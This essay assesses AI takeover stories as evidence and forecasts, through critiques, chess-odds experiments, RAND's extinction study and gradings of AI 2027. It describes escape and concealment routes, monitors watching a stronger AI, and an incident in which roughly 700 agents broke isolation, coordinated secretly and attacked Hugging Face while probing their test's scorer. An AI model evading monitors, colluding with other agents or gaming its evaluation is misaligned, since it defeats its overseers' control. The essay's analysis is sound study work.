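Because an author can declare that a takeover succeeds, the existence of a takeover story is also weak evidence that takeover is feasible. A good writer could produce a convincing one whether or not takeover is feasible. Suppose the chance of such a story appearing is 95% if takeover is feasible and 90% if it isn't. A reader who thought takeover had a 20% chance of being feasible should then raise that to about 21%. Many readers will raise it by much more, because they have just seen it happen in the story. They would learn more if an expert tried hard to find a step in the plan that would fail and found none.

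Optimistic stories have the same weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed accounts of how things go. In their experience, the optimistic accounts tend to make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Those accounts may well be right, but an author who writes that a safeguard held is only asserting that the humans succeed.

### Would Sable have got away with it?

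*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Lawfare, a law and national security website. One of its three questions is whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Kraus argues that it might not, because intelligence isn't the same as power.

Kraus treats the obstacles that Sable overcomes as a list of places where people could stop a real AI. Its makers could take it more seriously when the AI starts thinking in a language they can't read. AI companies and biological laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could continuously check a more capable AI's memory and messages for signs of malice. Each measure would make one of the story's steps less likely to work.

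He also finds the humans in the story implausibly passive. Sable can prove the Riemann hypothesis by the time its training ends, yet its makers do no real safety testing and no country has meaningful AI regulations. Intelligence agencies blame human hackers when they detect Sable's attacks, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Kraus thinks the world would have changed a great deal before anyone built something like Sable, perhaps after job losses and visible accidents had alarmed the public. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus answers that such a sweeping claim would need its own book.

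Yudkowsky and Soares thought they had made Galvanic fairly careful, though even a careful company could skip tests that Kraus would expect. But his criticism extends beyond Galvanic, because Sable's takeover also depends on the agencies and the public missing what is happening.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The modern army would win easily, but its weapons took many people nearly two centuries to develop and build, so the comparison depends on how quickly a superintelligence could close a similar gap. They expect it to rely on simulations, learn far more from existing data than people do, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research enormously but doubts that inventing radically new technology would be easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman.

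A superintelligence might also face billions of capable AI agents alongside billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares think these agents would side with each other rather than with us, because nobody would know how to make them loyal. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than they believe and may not have to be perfect to stop most of the agents from conspiring.

None of this shows that Sable would fail. Kraus himself says it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory. He identifies steps whose chances of success the authors chose, and gives reasons to think some are less likely to succeed in reality.

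### Playing Stockfish with extra pieces

Chess lets us measure how far intelligence can make up for a lack of resources. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared a fight between humanity and a superior AI to a game between an amateur and a grandmaster. He thought discussing how the fight would go was pointless, because the amateur would lose.

The blogger titotal replied that an amateur can beat a grandmaster who gives odds, which means starting with fewer pieces. Chess players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one, so each side starts with 39 points. titotal played against the chess engine Stockfish 14 on Lichess at its strongest setting, removing different pieces from the engine's side.

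| Pieces Stockfish lacked | titotal's extra material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 30% | Lost 1 game in 10 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won 2 of the 4 games described |
| Rook | 14% | First draw after about 20 games, first win about 30 games later |
| Knight | 8% | Lost all of a few games |

With an extra queen, titotal avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever possible. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, titotal had 50% more material than Stockfish (27 points to 18), and Stockfish had few pieces left to set traps with. titotal's rating is about 1,100. A player would need a rating of around 3,900 to score about 90% against Stockfish from the normal starting position, so the extra queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal.

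An extra rook helped much less, although it is worth only a point less than two bishops. It starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had normally won back most of the missing material.

titotal concluded that there will always be some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and computers. titotal also suggested that a less intelligent AI under human control might help defeat a more intelligent one. But the post acknowledges that the experiment tells us very little about what would count as an extra queen in such a conflict. Secret information, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against each other would all favour the more intelligent side, and chess has none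 of them.

One reader argued that nobody would discover the AI early, because a superintelligence would hide until it was sure of winning. On this view, humans would never have the advantage that the extra queen represents.

Even a large advantage is only useful to someone who knows how to exploit it. titotal quotes the chess grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the rank below grandmaster), perhaps 600 to his students, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway. As a child, titotal often lost to their father despite having an extra queen. Humans have plenty of experience of war but none of fighting a superintelligence, so we don't know how well we would use our resources against one.

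### Engines built to play from behind

Readers of titotal's post raised the more serious objection that Stockfish isn't designed to exploit weaker players. It chooses its moves assuming that the opponent will reply as well as it would. When it is a queen down, every move seems to lose, so it tends to put off defeat as long as possible instead of setting a trap that would fool an amateur. One reader had noticed its king running away from a losing endgame, which delayed checkmate but left the rest of its position undefended. Its developers also had little reason to prepare it for games that start without a queen.

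If this is right, a program designed for odds games should do much better. Volunteers have since built several from Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network chess engine. In a forum thread, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman, who helps to run them, explains that they avoid even exchanges because it is better to be behind by nine to eight than by five to four. Avoiding exchanges works directly against titotal's strategy. He also reports that in his group's tests against programs trained on human games, the Leela odds programs did far better at odds than any normal engine.

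According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, five of the programs had together played more than a million games on Lichess, about 698,000 of them without a queen. In another thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, Kaufman reports that Levy Rozman, an international master, won a match by only 3 games to 2 with an extra queen. At around the same time, the version that plays without a knight beat Alexei Sarana, a top player, by 12.5 to 0.5. Each player had only a few minutes per game.

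Kaufman ran a public test with a smaller handicap, which he describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started without its queen and its human opponent without one knight. The human therefore had 36 points of material to Leela's 30, or 20% more, which is close to titotal's advantage with two extra bishops. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games.

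At first, each player had three minutes for the whole game. After 300 games, Leela had scored over 86%, mostly against international masters, so Kaufman allowed players an extra second per move for the next 400-plus games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest fast-chess players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best, Felix Xie, lost by 32 to 25. Kaufman estimated that Leela, despite the missing queen, had performed like a player with an international rating of about 2600.

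This came partly from making the games long and awkward for the humans. Leela often played for blocked positions, where its opponent could hardly make progress without giving some material back. Players who won needed more than 70 moves on average.

The time limit helped Leela too. It performed over 100 points better in the faster games, though players had also gained experience before most of the slower ones. Kaufman expects its results to get noticeably worse with every added minute. But the Leela Chess Zero project reports that after an event in Jerusalem, a master with an extra rook no longer seems certain to beat Leela even in classical chess, where players have far more time.

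titotal's general claim survives, since Xiong won and no engine could win with a bare king. But anyone who had used the games against Stockfish to decide how large an advantage humans need would have chosen one that was much too small. titotal had tested a superhuman player that wasn't trying to exploit human weaknesses. An author who gives an AI great intelligence but no particular skill at manipulating its opponents may underestimate it in the same way.

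### RAND looks for a plan that works

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence". In it, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to describe how an AI could kill everyone. They were doing much the same work as the author of a takeover story, but they had to check whether each plan would succeed.

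In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the scientist Michael Vermeer explains that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They counted only the death of every human, so the collapse of civilisation didn't qualify. They considered whether an AI could cause extinction, but not whether it would want to.

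They examined three familiar threats. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their verdicts.

| Threat | RAND's verdict |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered disease | Unable to say whether extinction is likely, or to rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the climate | A true threat of extinction, though the AI's role is unclear |

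The team often argued from numbers. There are about 12,000 nuclear warheads, too few to irradiate all the world's farmland, and Vermeer argues that the fires they started would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. So even after a catastrophe, the AI would have to find and kill isolated survivors.

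They concluded that an AI would have to do four things to succeed: aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident. Overall, he thinks it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone.

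The hypothesis concerns scenarios that somebody can describe, so the study is limited by what three people could think of. The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) makes this criticism in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to three known threats, and that the team was trying to predict the choices of something vastly smarter than themselves. The RAND team did consider that a capable adversary might combine several methods, but people can still imagine a combination of known methods.

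A reader of the Observatory's reply asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The request was reasonable, but the Observatory could only have answered with a plan that humans had thought of. If a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable, the plans that matter most are ones nobody could put forward. That may be correct, but believers can say it after every failed search for a plan. The Observatory calls it frustrating that so much depends on which scenarios people find plausible.

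RAND's positive and negative findings therefore deserve different weight. If the team found one plan that would work, the lower-bound argument would apply, and a superintelligence would do at least as well. The climate scenario comes closest to such a plan, and the team calls it a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. If they found no plan, they may just not have been clever enough. But a negative finding carries more weight when it rests on a physical limit. A superintelligence couldn't make 12,000 warheads cover more farmland than they can reach, although it might find some other use for them.

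The Observatory also argues that RAND's standard was too demanding, because an AI could take control without killing everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. An AI that had gained control this way could later cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. The example shows that the number of deaths needed for extinction is a poor measure of how hard takeover is. It is somewhat one-sided, though, because the Dutch were also facing an invading army, and many other populations have fought on after far heavier losses.

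Extinction is a fair test for Yudkowsky and Soares, since MIRI, Soares's institute, expects superintelligence built with current methods to lead to it. For takeover stories in general, RAND's verdicts apply more to the ending than to the part in which the AI gains power.

### When each bias is larger

The more an AI's abilities exceed its author's, the more a story is likely to understate the danger. If the AI is only slightly better than people at planning, a team of good writers can probably think of most of what it would try, but if it is far better, it may have options that would let it win from positions where the author's version would lose. A story overstates the danger more when the author lets more doubtful steps succeed, and when the AI could do less if one of them failed.

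A takeover story is likely to understate the danger more than overstate it when its AI already holds a strong position and uses it in ways that have worked for people. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-5 has its owners' trust by 2028, and it uses advice and lobbying, which work for humans. If one approach failed, it could try another without revealing its aims. A real superintelligence in that position would probably need less time and luck than Agent-5 has in the story.

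A takeover story probably overstates the danger more than it understates it when a weak AI has to complete a long plan without anyone noticing. Sable and Gwern's Clippy are both in this position just after they escape. If either were discovered early, its opponents might be able to switch off its computers. Being far smarter than humans would help them avoid discovery, but at this stage they are closer to human ability than they will be later. Requiring new technology to work on a tight schedule adds to the overstatement, because nobody knows how much experimentation a superintelligence could skip.

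A single story can therefore understate the danger in one part and overstate it in another. *AI 2027* may well understate what Agent-5 could do in 2028 while overstating how likely Agent-5 is to get that far, since getting there depends on a 6–4 vote and on every later safeguard failing. If humans had an even chance of stopping the AI before then, and it always won otherwise, the overall danger would be 50% however capable it was afterwards.

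## How much can a takeover story tell us as a forecast?

A takeover story describes a takeover and the particular events that lead to it. The story can be wrong about almost all of those events and still be right that a takeover will happen. Readers therefore need to judge the events and the outcome separately, using different evidence.

### An easy call

Yudkowsky and Soares write that they can no more list the coming breakthroughs in order than describe the exact weather a month from now, but they are confident about the outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with current methods. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this kind of prediction an "easy call" and explain, "When almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable."

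There are easy calls about the weather too. In July, people in Oslo know that January will be colder, even though they can't tell whether it will snow on 14 January. They know this from centuries of experience and from understanding why winters are cold. There is no record of past superintelligences, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to rely on an explanation of why different paths would lead to the same outcome. Very roughly, they argue that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend, and that a far more capable AI with other goals would get its way.

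One story can't show that almost all paths lead to the same place, because it follows only one. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this when they write that "The arguments in Part I are what ultimately carry the case". The ten or a hundred stories they had no room for might help someone who can't imagine more than one way for things to go wrong. But even a hundred wouldn't show where almost all paths lead, because the authors would choose which ones to write, and an optimist could write a hundred with happy endings.

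*AI 2027* comes a little closer to an unbiased sample. Its authors worked forwards, and they say on its website that they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". This removes one source of bias, though their opinions still decide what happens at every step. But the two endings start from roughly the same premises, and what happens to humanity depends on how a committee votes, so the outcome is hard to predict even within the scenario.

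### Ten details and twenty routes

If a story has ten details, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. So even if a reader finds every detail believable, the odds are about eight to one against the whole story.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true. But he thinks specific hypotheses are valuable even when any particular one is unlikely. He and his co-writers therefore tried to make the scenario as plausible as they could at their chosen level of detail.

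But 11% isn't the chance of a takeover, because a takeover could still happen if many of the details turned out differently. For example, *AI 2027* puts its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By early 2026, its authors thought the real gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months. That makes the story wrong about the lead, but it doesn't obviously make a takeover less likely. It may make one more likely, since a company with rivals close behind would find it harder to slow down, which is how humans survive in the hopeful ending.

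To estimate the chance of a takeover, you have to consider every route to it. If twenty independent routes each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, even though a story about any one of them would be a very poor forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this reasoning to defences in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, another page on their book's website. They argue that even a huge effort to secure laboratories and computer networks would only close the routes people can foresee. They think a superintelligence would look for another route, and would most likely find one that nobody can anticipate today.

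The routes may not be independent, though, since all twenty might require the AI's goals to conflict with ours. In the table, each route still has a 2% chance overall, but all of them depend on one shared assumption.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Chance of each route if it is true | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 33% |
| 50% | 4% | 28% |
| 10% | 20% | 10% |
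| 2% | 100% | 2% |

In the bottom row, the other nineteen routes add nothing to the first. Someone who thinks a shared assumption is very unlikely has no reason to change their mind when shown a twenty-first route, however ingenious. Yudkowsky and Soares think the realistic time to stop a rogue superintelligence is before anyone creates it, which fits this point because all their routes require its creation.

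Sceptics can also argue against the endpoint by multiplying probabilities. Someone has to build an AI smarter than humans, it has to spread through the economy, and it has to overcome the advantages that humans start with. Any of these might fail or take a very long time. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book considers this a reasonable objection, but replies that it is hard to choose numbers that put the chance of the full disaster in the next decade below 5–10%. Five assumptions at 60% each give about 8%, but at 40% each they give about 1%, so the reply works only against someone who finds each assumption fairly likely.

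### Why added detail persuades

Each detail an author adds makes a story less likely to be true, but can make it seem more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one experiment, they questioned 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance that both this and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen that year.

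Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations, and the average estimate was 0.14%. A second group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension, and their average was 0.47%. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens in either case. But the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Since even professional forecasters made it, readers of a takeover story shouldn't expect to be immune.

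Yudkowsky and Soares write that for some people the danger from AI "feels a lot more real" once they vividly imagine one path to ruin. A takeover story may therefore be a useful correction for a reader who had never taken the possibility seriously. But a vivid story about something that won't happen would have much the same effect, so the reader may well overcorrect.

Details can also put readers off. In his Astral Codex Ten review, Scott Alexander complains that the Sable story is full of wild twists, and that each gives readers another chance to decide that it sounds crazy. He objects most to an invented technique that makes Sable much smarter when it runs on more chips at once. He doesn't find the technique especially implausible, but it moves the story away from what more moderate people expect, a world where many competing AIs gradually improve, and towards one where a single AI suddenly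 becomes dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, he writes, they should argue for it, because it is where they disagree with everyone else. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except to rig the story.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the endpoint doesn't depend on this technique, since their website lists several other ways the story could start. Alexander's complaint is still a good guide to reading takeover stories. A reader should look first for the details that determine whether the humans get a chance to react, and can ignore incidental details like the quarrel about Portugal that distracts Gwern's researcher.

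### Vinge's dates

People can check the part of a takeover story set before superintelligence, because it describes what companies, governments and fairly familiar AIs do by certain dates. Once the AI is far smarter than the story's writers, Vinge's Principle applies, and they can't expect to predict its moves correctly.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge separated the question of when superhuman machines would arrive from the question of what would happen afterward. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising such machines within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. For what would happen a month or two later, he had "only analogies", and he chose the rise of humankind.

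Vinge also listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, and new ideas would spread faster. He also described how the world would look if he was wrong. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the work of designing it, and we would be left with very powerful machines that never "woke up". So we can compare much of his essay with events, although he refused to say anything definite about life after the singularity.

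The result so far is inconclusive. Nothing of the kind happened before 2005, but few people in 1993 would have expected it to, and the later date hasn't arrived yet. The essay's abstract makes a stronger claim than its text, that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years". That deadline passed in 2023 without a superintelligence, although the "means" to create one arguably existed by then.

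### The story that stopped in 2026

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, tried a much more detailed forecast in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote a history of 2023, and continued up to 2026. He remarked that most authors write stories backwards from an ending they have chosen, whereas reality moves from past to future. Writing the essay made it "painfully obvious" to him how little he knew, and he fully expected the world to diverge from it quickly.

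Kokotajlo's essay predicting the world in 2026 diverged from events less than he expected. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the essay with him and called it "frighteningly accurate". More than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo predicted a wave of hype about chatbots in 2023 and a fight over chips between the United States and China. He wrote that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer before they answered, and that useful AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was at each point, and that he had been lucky with the exact years.

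He also made some large mistakes. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate territories with their own ideologies, which mostly didn't happen. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He predicted that developers would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. They mostly used problems in mathematics, programming and web research instead. He was therefore right that developers would create agents but wrong about how, which is the kind of accuracy one might hope for in a takeover story.

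Kokotajlo had planned to continue his 2021 essay until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In the essay, he said he stopped at 2026 because he wanted feedback before writing about 2027 and later. When he introduced *AI 2027* in 2025, he said he had "chickened out". Neither reason was that he had hit Vinge's opaque wall. But because he stopped, the essay contains no superintelligence and no takeover, so its success isn't evidence of how well he can predict either one.

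Collier asked him how much his record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*. He answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The 2021 essay covered the change from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and finally to agents. *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, so he thinks it may be harder to get right. Selection is also a problem, because many people made predictions about AI in 2021 and we are now looking at one of the best.

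### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that people can check it later. The AI Futures Project published its own first check of the story in February 2026, as *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each of 15 quantities, the report estimates how fast reality was moving compared with the story. Overall, it found that progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

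The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. The authors expected AIs to improve from 72% to 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the story.

The overall figure also depends on how the authors combined the results. They first averaged the predictions within each category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. They chose the lower figures because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they consider a less useful sign of progress than what the AIs can do. That choice made their own forecast look worse, so it is unlikely to be self-serving.

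In the story, AIs go from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The authors published it in April 2025, so this process starts 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after. At 65% of the story's pace, it would start after about 32 months and end after about 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

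Later results were closer to the story, as the table shows.

| Date of grading | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65% |
| July 2026 | "More like 75%" |
| August 2026 | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead, on one measure |

The August figure comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The November figure comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and measures something narrower. METR, which tests how capable AI systems are, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* reaches five months later.

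This result is important if it's right, because the rest of the plot depends on AI speeding up AI research. But it rests on one estimate for one company, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. The authors hadn't expected the result. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model put its probability below 4%.

Their expectations have changed just as much. They became more cautious during 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo then moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. In November, they both thought that an AI able to replace all human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.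 Two people who wrote the same story and studied the same evidence were more than two years apart in August, and both changed their minds substantially within three months.

All four results in the table come from people grading their own work. In an outside assessment, the blog Second Thoughts highlighted one especially low score, 17% for how much AI was speeding up research. One of the graders replied that the score was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping in early 2025, not because the help had grown so slowly. An outsider could reasonably have scored this differently. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default instead of a possibility.

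A pace below 100% also isn't much of a failure for *AI 2027*. When it came out, Astral Codex Ten suggested thinking of it as a fast scenario at about the 80th percentile, so the team saw roughly a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. If the team was well calibrated, events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

### What a good grade leaves open

These scores all concern the period before superintelligence, and mostly the speed of progress during it. None of them measures whether Agent-4's goals would differ from its makers' or whether Agent-5 could take over. Alignment is much harder to grade than test scores or revenue. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a statement like "the model was aligned" until something goes properly wrong.

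Someone can also predict the next year's test scores well without understanding where AI is heading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than people who expected it later. But someone can also expect it later because they think the tests are a poor guide to real progress. According to Epoch AI, whether the tests are a good guide is a crucial difference between Lifland and people at Mechanize, an AI start-up. If both sides expect the same scores, those scores can't show which side is right.

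The evidence is more useful where people with opposing views disagree about the near future. If AI research had not sped up at all by 2030, *AI 2027*'s route to superintelligence would look much less plausible. The November results are evidence against the view that AI couldn't meaningfully accelerate its own development, but very weak evidence against the view that it will and that the resulting AIs will do as people ask.

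### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, real AIs did something that resembles the early chapters of a takeover story. While OpenAI was testing how well a large group of its agents could handle computer security problems, some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

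METR published its investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

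This supports the stories' claim that AIs can cooperate on a large scale to do something their makers never intended. It also helps to answer how well AIs can hack without human help. *AI 2027* predicted that the leading AI of late 2025 would be a good hacker. When the team behind it graded this prediction in February, they judged that AIs were very good at helping humans hack but weren't sure how well AIs could do it alone.

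The motive fits less well. Clippy, Agent-5 and Sable have aims that reach far beyond their immediate task, and they seek power because it would help with almost anything. The agents in July were trying to find out how their test was being marked. Gwern's HQU also starts by thinking about the computers that set its reward, so the incident could be seen as an early stage of what happens in that story. But it also resembles a much more mundane case in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, where a chatbot rewarded for long conversations starts stalling to prolong them, and the company notices and changes the reward. METR's finding is compatible with either reading.

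The humans did slightly better than in the stories. Kraus had thought it implausible that nobody would suspect an AI of Sable's attacks. OpenAI did identify its agents, but only a week after the attack had ended. In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4 despite the warnings. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

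We should be careful about counting such matches after the event, because the stories contain hundreds of details and almost any serious AI accident would match some of them. And people can only investigate the attacks they discover. Sable and Clippy succeed because nobody discovers them in time, so a failed attack by much weaker agents gives us little evidence about whether a better-hidden one would work.

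### What a story is good for

Kokotajlo thinks the main benefit of a detailed scenario is what the author learns by writing it. Sometimes the author discovers that a possibility that sounded absurd consists of steps that each make sense, or finds a plot hole and can't fix it. His 2021 essay quotes the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted somebody to write down the size of the world economy for every year until an intelligence explosion. Shlegeris said he couldn't write even one consistent version unless AI took off ridiculously fast. If you can't tell a consistent story about what you expect, some of your beliefs probably conflict, but beliefs that fit together may still all be false.

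Writing a story can also raise questions that the author would never have thought to ask. When Kokotajlo reached the part of his essay where millions of people talk to chatbots, he realised that people would ask the chatbots whether they had feelings. He then had to work out how companies would train the chatbots to answer. He expected flat denials at first and more varied answers later, and told Collier that he had been partly right.

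A story also gives critics something definite to disagree with. Two people may argue for an hour about "fast takeoff" before they notice that they mean different things by it, which is less likely if each has written down what they expect in 2027. *AI 2027* invited competing scenarios, with prizes planned for the best. One critic replied with *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. METR's estimate already casts some doubt on the second prediction. After 2027, anyone will be able to check both the critic's list and the story against what happened.

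We may eventually know whether a takeover story's authors were right about the pace of AI research and how companies responded to warnings, but we still won't have learned from the story how likely a takeover is. To estimate that, a reader has to judge whether developers can give an AI the goals they intend and how much power intelligence brings, and an author can't settle those questions by choosing what happens in the plot.
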